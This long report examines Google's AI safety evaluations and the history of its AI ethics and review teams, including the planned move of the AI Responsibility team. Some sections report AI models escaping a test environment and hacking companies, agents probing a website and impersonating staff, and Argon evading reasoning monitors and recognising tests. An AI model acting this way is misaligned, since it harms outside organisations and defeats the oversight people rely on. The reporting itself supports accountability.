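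The evaluators also asked Gemini 3 Pro open-ended questions and had specialists judge the answers. Its answers were generally accurate but contained little that was new, and they lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need. Other specialists worked through attack scenarios, comparing the model's help at each stage with a summary of what a person could find on the internet. This comparison is central to the method because a model that repeats public information adds little danger, even if the information is alarming. In these scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved the user time.

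Written tests do not measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Google therefore also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory tasks with help from language models or with the internet alone. One of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the trial gave only indirect evidence about its successor.

Finally, experts weigh all of this and decide whether they can rule out severe harm. No score determines their decision, so the transfer could affect the weapons work at this step without changing the published test scores.

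For Argon, Google added an assessment against the lower tracked level. It also added a check for deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). The check suggests that the weapons testers were still learning from the safety researchers who stayed in DeepMind, although the testers may have done this work before they changed departments.

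Google's finding on biological information applies to Argon without safeguards. The safeguards include filtered training data, programs that screen requests and answers, and action against the accounts of people who misuse the model. Google tested the safeguards separately, using coverage tests to check whether they catch the kinds of request they should and robustness tests to check how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

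The word "approaching" makes it hard to tell which rules apply. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google explained that when it cannot rule out that a model has *reached* a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards. A model that may be approaching the level could be just below it or some way off.

### A critic's reading

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length and found most of its conclusions unsurprising. He did not think Argon was cause for major alarm. But he found the report frustrating. He thought it often focused on the wrong details, and he frequently could not tell what a score meant. He called the table of danger thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

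His most serious charge is selective comparison. Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in his view it chose whichever made Argon look better. He thought this was clearest in the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Critics of the transfer fear this kind of softening from a policy department, but marketing staff, engineers and researchers also like flattering comparisons. Selective comparison would be evidence about the transfer only if it had been less common in Google's earlier reports.

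thezvi also wanted to know more about the safeguards, which Google keeps vague to protect trade secrets. He noted that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier models, and that the evidence on how far this distorts the results points both ways. He also reported that Argon can often evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Google does not appear to have replied to his review.

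### Break-ins during a test

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The intrusions happened in May, during a test that one of Google's partners ran, and Google publicly confirmed them about four months later, in September.

Most of that wait came before the planned transfer, so Global Affairs' new responsibility for the evaluators can't explain it. The way Google organises its disclosures is a more likely contributor. Google publishes model cards and safety reports alongside releases, so an accident during testing has no set date for disclosure. If the company later abandons the model, it may never publish a report that would normally include the accident.

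It would also help to know when Google told the three companies. Early notice lets a victim repair the damage and publish the facts without the developer's permission. For example, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which AI agents probed the institute's website and impersonated its staff during an outside evaluation. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reported that the evaluator, Trajectory Labs, identified the agents as Gemini 4 Argon and alerted Epoch AI the morning after discovering the first attempts, though Epoch AI had not verified which model was involved.

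OpenAI had a larger problem in the same months. After its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, the company reviewed its other tests and notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have breached or otherwise affected them (McKay, 2026, *OpenAI Has Sent Notices of Sketchy AI Behavior to Over 100 Organizations*). Journalists and officials were therefore already looking for such cases when the Gemini intrusions became public. Without that attention, Google might have taken longer to confirm the intrusions.

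### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google prepared Argon while falling behind its rivals. In May 2026, it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual developer conference and promised to release it the next month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines in all. Google also lost two of its best-known researchers in a single week in June: Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on protein structure, went to Anthropic. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time".

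Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. Nobody in these accounts blamed the safety tests, so the missed dates don't show that evaluators could delay a launch. Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro in August, but eventually shelved it and focused on Gemini 4.

Delaying a model's release does not necessarily give evaluators more time, because developers who are trying to fix the model keep producing new versions, and test results for one version may not hold for the next. Google's evaluators had already dealt with a mild form of this problem with Gemini 3 Pro. They ran the full set of weapons tests on an earlier version, then ran a smaller set on the final version to look for changes that would require a new assessment.

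By the end of September, Google badly needed a success, and Argon was one. Engadget reported that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a composite index of benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis, at 60% of the cost per task. Every week of restricted access meant lost sales, but Google restricted the model anyway, which suggests that the risks mattered in its decision.

Google also had political reasons for caution. In June, the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, and it later set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Google joined that process to avoid a similar conflict, in the view of The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Global Affairs would have favoured a restricted release on those grounds, whatever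 the evaluators had found. Argon's launch is therefore weak evidence of how Google would treat a warning when officials were not paying attention.

### Grades from outside

Outside reviewers grade what companies publish, so their work is more useful for assessing the 2025 reports than for assessing the transfer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July comparison of seven models, described the chemical and biological reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 higher, with more than ten evaluations, and found no evaluations for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

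The institute also publishes an AI Safety Index. Institute staff gather public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts grades the companies. Google DeepMind received a D+ in December 2024, a C− in July 2025 and a C in December 2025. The grades rose while Google's evaluators were in the lab, but the last came nine months before the transfer.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a narrower review, checked chemical and biological reporting against a checklist called STREAM. How Google compared with Anthropic and OpenAI depended on the item. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's virology results, which the other two companies omitted, but it left out the scores of human experts, which they included. The intervals show how precise a result is, but without the expert scores a reader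 can't tell whether the model outperforms a trained virologist.

Argon's report would probably earn Google a better grade on most scales of this kind because it contains much more. But a disclosure grade could rise even if the evaluators had lost access, since reviewers see only the tests that Google ran and reported.

### Separating the move from everything else

Argon's tests were probably under way before the team changed departments, because Google was already training Gemini 4 in early August. Some of the evaluators' studies take a long time. For example, they recruited 610 people to measure manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro and got approval from an ethics committee chaired by outside academics. The 217-page report largely resulted from decisions made while the team was still in DeepMind.

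Other causes could also explain why the report grew. Google wrote that it had expanded its reporting because AI was advancing quickly, which called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". There are also more dangers to discuss when a model is more capable. Accidents at rival companies had made officials more suspicious, and the new American vetting process, the White House accord and European legal duties gave Google more reasons to document its work. Google also had a strong reason to make its next safety report a good one, because its own staff had just objected to the reorganisation.

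A better comparison would use the work of DeepMind's technical safety researchers, who did not move, as a control. The Gemini 3 Pro report has about five pages on automated AI research and misalignment, the subjects closest to their work. The Argon report has at least 29 pages on loss of control. The weapons assessment grew at a broadly similar rate, from fewer than three pages to about 12, so it shows no obvious sign of neglect so far. Page counts are a crude measure, and Google does not disclose which team writes which chapter. But if the weapons assessment becomes thinner in later reports and the chapter on loss of control does not, the transfer will be a more plausible cause, because both cover the same models, released under the same commercial and political pressure.

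## DeepMind's own safeguards against Google, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind's founders worried about Google's control over their work long before Google moved the AI Responsibility team. When they sold the lab in 2014, Google agreed to an ethics board and to limits on military use. The founders later asked for a separate legal structure, and DeepMind's health division invited outsiders to inspect and publicly criticise its work. But Google owned the lab throughout, and an owner can usually undo a subsidiary's promises.

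### The ethics board

DeepMind declined to say who sat on the ethics board, and Google published neither the board's terms nor any record of its meetings. Without those documents, outsiders cannot check what the board was entitled to see, whether it ever met, or whether it objected to or blocked any research.

Even a well-drafted agreement would have been hard to enforce, because after the sale Google owned DeepMind, the other party to it. DeepMind's managers could in theory have sued, but Google could have replaced the directors who authorised the case. Google would have found it harder to abandon the agreement if a charity or university had also had its own right to sue.

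### The talks on a separate legal structure

In May 2021, Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had failed to win more independence from Google after years of trying (*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*). The lab's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*) and a legal structure that non-profit groups use.

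These options would have limited Google's power to different degrees. In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have kept some of the shares, and other owners would have gained some influence. A non-profit body usually has no shareholders to give it orders, and its directors must serve the purpose written into its founding documents. According to the Journal's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build; that argument applies to any corporate owner, even a well-behaved one.

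Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over. He also said an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Such a board can have real power because senior executives can stop a project that outside advisers could only criticise. But these executives worked for the company whose control the founders had wanted to limit.

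DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google had covered the lab's large losses and wanted to profit from its research, so it had reason to refuse a structure that might deny it the results. The founders' best chance to demand one had been in 2014, when Google still needed them to agree to the sale. Afterwards, their main threat was to resign, which would have meant leaving the lab's technology behind.

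### DeepMind Health and its reviewers

The public record on DeepMind's health division is much fuller. In July 2015, doctors at the Royal Free London, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), approached DeepMind, which founded DeepMind Health the following February. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that warned staff when a patient's blood tests pointed to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms at first. At the time, the alerts came from a standard NHS formula rather than AI, and they saved doctors from repeatedly checking a computer for results.

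In October and November 2015, the Royal Free gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so it could test the app. The hospital had signed the original agreement with Google UK rather than with DeepMind. After New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, the hospital and DeepMind signed a new agreement that November. DeepMind Health later conceded that the first agreement could have given much more detail about the project and the hospital's instructions.

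DeepMind announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched DeepMind Health. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder behind the division, personally chose nine people with relevant expertise and a reputation for speaking their minds. "We need people like that, to yell at us," he wrote in the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017).

The reviewers had unusual freedom. They signed no secrecy agreements, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and set their own agenda. DeepMind only required them to publish a report each year. It gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to pay the difference. The reviewers were unpaid.

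The reviewers used the money to pay for checks on things they could not judge themselves. A security firm entered DeepMind's data centre and tested the app and the servers. It found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. Specialists recommended by the medical royal colleges assessed whether the projects would help patients, and a consultancy studied how staff used Streams. A lawyer, Peter Wainman, read the full hospital contracts, including the parts DeepMind had deleted from the public versions.

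Wainman concluded that DeepMind was only a data processor, a company that handles personal data on someone else's instructions. The Royal Free was the data controller, which decides what the data are for and carries most of the legal responsibility. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence, but thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the patient records with its own data.

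The day before the panel published its report in July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, announced its ruling that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act by giving DeepMind patient details to test the app. The hospital had to give a formal undertaking to put matters right. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and public fears about a technology company working in health care.

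The campaign group medConfidential thought the reviewers had been far too lenient. It said DeepMind was still breaking privacy law, and that a letter from the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, showed the company had known this since December 2016. The reviewers relied on their lawyer's view that the hospital was responsible for any breach during testing. That may have been legally correct, but they had promised to hold DeepMind to a higher standard than the law did, and they declined to comment further on this point.

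DeepMind acted on much of the panel's other advice. It published new hospital contracts, worked on the security weaknesses and greatly expanded its consultation with patients. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) praised these changes but complained that DeepMind had still not clearly explained its relationship with Google.

### The warnings of June 2018

In their second report, the reviewers examined DeepMind Health's business model. They had seen no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts they read restricted DeepMind's use of the data. But they could not say how the division would make money. It might earn its profits abroad, or exist mainly to improve Alphabet's reputation or bring customers to Google's cloud. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reported the panel's concern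 that people would suspect a hidden agenda.

The panel also asked whether Alphabet could later order DeepMind Health to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law would still apply, but many of DeepMind's commitments went further than the law required, and the panel asked, "Could this all be ended?" It recommended that DeepMind entrench its separation from Alphabet and find ways to make its public promises last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. It also wanted DeepMind to specify which data it could ever transfer to other parts of Alphabet.

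DeepMind's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but a breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud service. The reviewers thought Google's cloud was secure and saw no plan to use patient data for advertising, but they warned that some people would consider the promise broken. They asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

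The panel also depended on DeepMind for its future. Under new terms, members were to receive £6,157 a year and had to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, had the final say on new members. These terms did not necessarily make the reviewers timid, and their second report was more pointed than their first. But they could not stop a project, and nobody outside the company could require it to keep the panel.

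In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote on DeepMind's behalf that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". The company had recently appointed three new reviewers, so it seems to have expected the panel to continue.

### Streams goes to Google

Five months after the report, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) wrote in *Scaling Streams with Google* that Google's size and experience would help bring the app to nurses and doctors everywhere, and that access to these resources had been one of their reasons for selling the lab in 2014. The team would stay in London under Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon, and hospitals would keep control of patient data.

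The announcement did not mention the independent review panel, but a person close to the matter said that DeepMind would wind it up, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent review panel*. The company said it had designed the panel for a British entity, and the health division would now be part of a global one. This was a better reason to widen the panel's remit or add members from other countries than to abolish it, since the same team would go on serving the same British hospitals from the same city.

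Google had discussed restructuring the panel but was disbanding it by April 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Engadget reported that members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's ability to stay independent of Google. In 2017 the panel had described its access as almost unfettered. Access may have worsened later, or members may have been more critical in private than in their reports.

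The timing mattered because the hospitals still had to decide whether to accept Google in DeepMind's place. The panel could have investigated the new arrangement for them and published its findings.

### Did Google break the promise on patient data?

Julia Powles, a New York University researcher who had previously criticised DeepMind's health work, called the transfer "totally unacceptable" and "trust demolition". She said DeepMind had repeatedly given assurances that patient data from its NHS work would never go to Google, and had now announced that it would (Kahn, 2018, *Google Merges DeepMind Health App With Other AI Efforts*).

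Sam Smith of medConfidential told The Verge (2018) that DeepMind and Suleyman had insisted they would not give data to Google, but that their promise did not stop Alphabet from giving Google the whole of DeepMind Health. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* cited a 2016 BBC article that had also described DeepMind as keeping Streams data from Google.

The company replied that the hospitals remained in charge of the data and would decide how it was used. That was true, but it didn't answer Powles, who objected to Google holding the records at all, whatever the limits on their use. Many patients had probably understood the promise as she did. If so, the promise was broken when Google became the data processor, even if Google never looked at a record for its own purposes.

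The narrower promise, that Google would not combine medical records with its data about users, had stronger legal backing. The hospital contracts allowed DeepMind to use patient data only for care and under the hospitals' instructions. Google could not lawfully drop those limits just by reorganising its subsidiaries.

### The hospitals' choice

Google could move DeepMind's employees by an internal decision, but it needed the hospitals' agreement to take over their contracts with DeepMind. Under English law, replacing one party to a contract with another (novation) requires everyone involved to consent. The transfer took ten months. Negotiations over contracts and data-sharing agreements were part of the reason, according to Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google with some NHS partnerships in tow*.

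Five of the six hospital trusts had signed by September 2019, as Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported. They made different uses of the right to choose:

| Hospital trust | Work with DeepMind | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Streams, in use | Accepted Google and planned to move Streams to its cloud |
| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams, in use | Accepted Google |
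| Taunton and Somerset | Streams, stopped after a pilot in 2018 | Accepted Google for the two years left on the contract |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | Research on eye scans | Accepted Google |
| University College London Hospitals | Research on planning cancer radiotherapy | Accepted Google |
| Yeovil District Hospital | Examined whether Streams could help its staff | Ended the contract |

Yeovil had signed a five-year contract, so leaving was a real use of its power. It had concluded that it didn't need the app. It did not say that it objected to Google, and it stayed in contact with Google Health about future technology. The case shows that a hospital could refuse, but it is poor evidence that any hospital refused to protect privacy.

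The Royal Free and Imperial were less free to refuse Google in practice, because their doctors already relied on Streams. Refusing would have meant replacing the app or persuading DeepMind to run it without most of the people who had built it. The Royal Free said it had replaced its agreements after careful consideration, and stressed that it was still the data controller and would decide how anyone used the data. University College London Hospitals described tighter arrangements for its research data, which were anonymised and encrypted. Only a few approved researchers could see the data, and the system logged every access automatically.

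The two research hospitals also gave up a separation from Google that DeepMind had appeared to offer. In November 2018, The Verge reported that only the commercial team would move, while research on eye disease and breast cancer would stay under DeepMind's control. That plan lasted less than a year. By September 2019, Moorfields and University College London Hospitals had transferred their research agreements as well, and DeepMind announced that the research would continue as part of Google Health. The hospitals agreed to the change, and their consent was the only part of it that Google could not decide alone.

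### Ethics and Society

To strengthen its ethics work from within, DeepMind also launched DeepMind Ethics and Society in October 2017, between the panel's two reports. This research unit studied the moral and social questions raised by AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of its advisers. Unlike the health reviewers, it did not inspect particular projects, and DeepMind gave it no publicly stated right to approve or stop anything.

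The unit's name later fell out of use. DeepMind continued to employ ethics researchers, but it is unclear how much of the original unit survived in the AI Responsibility team. Companies seldom need to close a research unit of this kind, because they can move its staff to new managers and subjects until little of the original purpose is left, without giving outsiders grounds to object.

The health safeguards had depended heavily on Suleyman. He had chosen the members of the review panel, argued with DeepMind's lawyers to spare them secrecy agreements, and kept the final say over new members. In 2018, the panel asked what would happen to DeepMind's promises if the company's managers left. The panel no longer existed by December 2019, when Suleyman announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

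### What outsiders could enforce

The hospitals kept their rights through the transfer because Google needed their signatures, and data protection law applied to Google Health as it had to DeepMind. But DeepMind or its owner could end the reviewers' role, the broad promise about Google and the division's separate place in the lab without asking anyone, and did so within about a year of the panel's warning. The ethics board and the proposed non-profit structure depended on Google's goodwill from the start.

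Outside enforcement also has limits. The ICO ruled about 20 months after the Royal Free handed over the records, and it acted against the hospital, which had less money and technical knowledge than DeepMind. The ICO also required an audit, in which the law firm Linklaters later found the hospital's use of Streams lawful but in need of some improvements. By then DeepMind had been running the app for years. A regulator can also enforce only existing law, which did not require companies to pay independent critics.

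The hospitals might have filled that gap by writing the review panel into their contracts, so that whoever ran Streams had to fund it and give it access to the records. Google would then have had to keep the panel or persuade each hospital to give it up. Google's AI evaluators have no obvious equivalent of those hospitals. People who use Gemini agree to terms of service but do not negotiate over who tests the model, and people whom a dangerous model might harm may have no contract with Google.

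## Google's earlier reorganisations of its AI ethics teams, 2019 to 2024

Google also tried to bring outsiders into its decisions about AI, but for a much shorter time than DeepMind Health did. In late March 2019, it announced an eight-member outside council to advise on difficult questions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. The AGI Futures Council, made up of managers and board members, now considers such questions.

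That left Google's own employees to judge its AI projects and research papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the company reorganised the teams that did this work four times.

### The review of sensitive topics

Google added a second check to its review of research papers in June 2020, according to three employees. The standard review looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. The new check also required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. Reuters revealed the procedure that December in a story that Insurance Journal republished as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

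Google listed dozens of sensitive topics. Some, such as analysing faces or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, involve obvious ethical risks. Others, including China, the oil industry, telecoms and self-driving vehicles, look more like commercial or diplomatic worries. Google also listed studies of bias in its own services, so a researcher who wanted to check whether a Google product treated some people unfairly first had to speak to colleagues who might have to defend it in public.

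Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. It described changes to these papers:

| Subject of the paper | In the draft | What happened in review | In the published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, as YouTube does | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation | A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" | The systems can promote accurate information and fairness; no mention of Google products |
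| Software that understands a foreign language | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | Reviewers asked for a change, according to one source | The authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, fixed inaccurate translations |
| Language models that reveal personal data and copyrighted text | An account of how this could break copyright or European privacy law | Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails | The technical finding, without the legal risks |

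Google allowed all three papers to be published, and the third still said that a model could reproduce a page of a Harry Potter book. The authors mostly cut discussion of what the findings meant for Google, which left the published version almost as informative as the draft for engineers but less informative for regulators.

Some of this editing is defensible. Computer scientists are rarely experts in copyright, and a company's lawyers can reasonably object when its employees suggest in print that its technology breaks the law. The change to the recommendation paper is harder to defend, because the authors replaced a list of dangers with a list of benefits. However, the manager added that a positive tone "doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". The published paper also did not credit Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

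Reuters attributed these changes to a senior manager and company reviewers, and did not establish that policy staff personally asked for any of them. But Google had given policy staff a formal role in the review process, and papers critical of its products came out milder. The case is the most direct evidence from Google of what can happen to research when a company's policy and press staff help to review it. The authors worked in research teams at the time, but this did not exempt their papers from the review.

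Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. On an internal page, it had justified the procedure by saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Jeff Dean, the senior vice-president who spoke for Google on its research that month, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That number makes a general ban on criticism seem unlikely, though it doesn't show how many of the papers criticised Google.

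### Timnit Gebru's departure

Dean was responding to a dispute over another paper. Timnit Gebru, who led a 12-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left Google in early December 2020. She had argued in a co-written paper that AI that mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish the paper, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Dean objected that the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing work under way to reduce them.

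Reuters could not find out whether the paper went through the sensitive-topics review, so the dispute is weak evidence about that procedure. Dean's objection does resemble the request for a positive tone. An ordinary academic reviewer might also have raised it, but would usually have asked for an extra paragraph. Mitchell told Reuters that if Google stopped experts from publishing on grounds unrelated to good peer review, it had "a serious problem of censorship". Google ousted her in February 2021.

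That month, Google put its responsible AI teams under one leader (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). The new head, Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, promised to double the size of the ethics team. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), Google said that the combined group was growing to 200 experts. It had also changed its research review to make it more consistent and transparent "after a prominent researcher left".

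Google had reportedly promised its teams clear rules for reviewing sensitive topics, but two former employees, Hanna and Baker, had seen little progress on the company's goals, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, thought the company was heading in the right direction, but said the YouTube and Safe Search teams were exceptions in actively asking for ethics reviews.

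Enlarging the team did not end disputes over what its members could publish. In late 2022, the Google scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi co-wrote a paper arguing that large AI models could not be both robust and private. Google questioned his involvement under its name, so he published under his academic affiliation instead. Omitting the company's name leaves a paper's findings intact, but readers no longer learn that they came from someone inside the company. El-Mhamdi left Google in February 2023.

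By April 2023, the Responsible Innovation team had taken over the sensitive-topics review, which it applied to research in areas such as biometrics and children. Google has since broken up that team, and it is unclear who runs the review now.

### Responsible Innovation

Google set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, with half a dozen full-time employees, to check projects against its new AI Principles. Kent Walker, the head of Global Affairs, announced the first formal review structure that December, when Google had already completed more than 100 reviews, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. Google's policy department was therefore involved in AI review long before 2026.

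Product teams formed the lowest of three tiers. Responsible Innovation and several specialised committees made up the middle tier, and a council of senior product, research and business executives took the hardest cases. Some committees had real power. In Google Cloud, four senior executives all had to agree before the company took on certain custom AI projects. They turned down many proposals for software to judge people's creditworthiness, because it might treat women or minorities unfairly. Cloud eventually paused all custom work of that kind.

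Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) announced that Responsible Innovation had moved into the company's Office of Compliance and Integrity, for "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". That office was part of Global Affairs by early 2024, and probably at the time of the move. Google had therefore placed AI reviewers in its policy department about four years before it planned to move the AI Responsibility team there.

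The reviewers could still slow a project down. When Google tested its image generator Imagen, the reviewers saw that pictures of people could lead to deepfakes and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked pictures of people even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because rival products allowed them. Researchers then used 20,000 synthetic faces to test whether software could filter out realistic ones, and Google relaxed the ban to allow unrealistic faces. It still decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

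### The Bard review

Bard, the chatbot Google built to compete with ChatGPT, put the team under much greater commercial pressure. In 2021, the executive council had decided that Google should not launch any large language model without a full AI Principles review. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, senior managers declared a "code red". Jen Gennai, who led Responsible Innovation, told her team at a meeting that it might have to compromise so that products could come out faster. She said child safety still required a perfect score, but 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, described the meeting.

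Employees who tried Bard reported alarming answers. One said that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the launch. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks, according to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023).

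Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She also told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether a launch should go ahead.

Whether Gennai played down the risks remains in dispute. But if the recommendation had been removed, the executives who approved Bard may not have known that two people who had assessed the risks wanted to stop the launch, even if the list of risks they read was longer. A list of risks is normal for any new product, and an executive in a hurry can approve a product with a long one. A recommendation to stop is harder to overlook, because the executive has to reject it and may later have to explain why.

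Gennai's rule also gave reviewers less power than Google's older procedure, which let them decide single-product cases themselves. Google could reasonably leave the Bard decision to executives, because it planned to put the same technology into many products. That would explain why the reviewers didn't make the final decision, but not why they weren't allowed to give advice.

The Bard review is the closest precedent for the 2026 transfer, because Gennai's reviewers probably worked in Global Affairs at the time. Working outside the product divisions did not protect them from pressure to meet the launch schedule. The employees in these accounts blamed the race with OpenAI, and none blamed lobbyists. The pressure from that race reached the reviewers through their own manager. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that Google had instructed them not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. They also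 said that it had split the teams building new features into silos, so that ordinary employees could not see the full picture.

Later events don't settle who was right about Bard. Google said it was pleased with the chatbot's reception and that observers recognised that the launch was cautious. The reviewers may have overestimated the danger, or the extra guardrails may have reduced it.

### From one team to many

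Google reported in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) that it had done more than 500 reviews that year, or about two every working day. This was over twice as many as the year before. Google also wrote that it reviewed all its generative AI projects, but in April two employees had told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud. Google may have tightened the rule during the year, or the employees may have had a stricter idea of what counted as a review.

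Google was already preparing to divide the work among several departments, and was building AI reviews into the system it used for other business risks. In January 2024, as OODA Loop reported, it split up the Responsible Innovation team. Pichai wrote that April that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" to Trust and Safety, the central department that deals with harmful content and misuse. He did not name the teams, but many members of Responsible Innovation were probably among those who moved.

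DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council already reviewed the most advanced models, so the break-up mattered more for products built on Gemini than for Gemini itself. Spreading out the reviews gives them to people who know each product well but may also share its deadlines. A central team can compare cases across the company and notice when one division gets approval for something that another had to drop.

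### Closer to the models or closer together

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, some of which replaced white people with people of other races. Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable", Fox Business reported. Google had held Imagen back in 2022 partly because of how it depicted people. By 2023, the company had decided to offer realistic images of people, subject to strict testing. The Gemini failure suggests the testing was not good enough, though it doesn't show whether reviewers missed the problem or were ignored.

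Two months later, Pichai moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams to DeepMind, along with its remaining model builders, so the ethics researchers were moving to where the models were built. In his note to staff, he presented the changes as a way to involve these teams "at crucial points in the development cycle" and to clarify who was accountable. The whole reorganisation was also meant to help the company work faster.

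Google has given different reasons for its moves over the years:

| Date | Teams | New home | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Dozens of responsible AI research and technical teams | One organisation under Marian Croak | Better coordination |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | Central governance of all products |
| Early 2024 | Other responsibility teams | Trust and Safety | More investment in AI testing |
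| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | Closeness to where developers build the models |
| 2026, as planned | AI Responsibility team | Global Affairs | Bringing responsibility teams closer together |

The reason for the 2026 transfer is much like those from 2021 and 2022, but it is in tension with the one from April 2024. The 2024 and 2026 reasons can both be right if they apply to different kinds of work.

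Putting reviewers in one team helps most when they apply the same rules to many products. Google Cloud's committees first rejected a credit-scoring product in 2019 and revisited the question in 2020. By the time they paused custom work in that field, they could draw on several earlier cases. Reviewers scattered across product teams would each have seen one proposal and might have reached different answers. Central reviewers need to know what a product will do and who will use it, but can learn most of that from documents and meetings.

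Working close to developers matters most for people who change how a model behaves. Croak's researchers built methods for measuring and reducing bias, and developers are more likely to use a method if they work beside its inventor. The AI Responsibility team's weapons testers also depend on Gemini's developers, though they don't build the model themselves, so Pichai's reason from April 2024 fits them better than the reason Google gave in 2026. If Google answered that testers can get the access they need from another department, it would have to explain why the Responsible AI teams could not have done the same in 2024.

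Neither reason concerns the researchers' freedom to publish. Some of the people who joined DeepMind in April 2024 may now be on the AI Responsibility team, although Google has not said so. If they are, the planned transfer would put them in their third department in less than three years.

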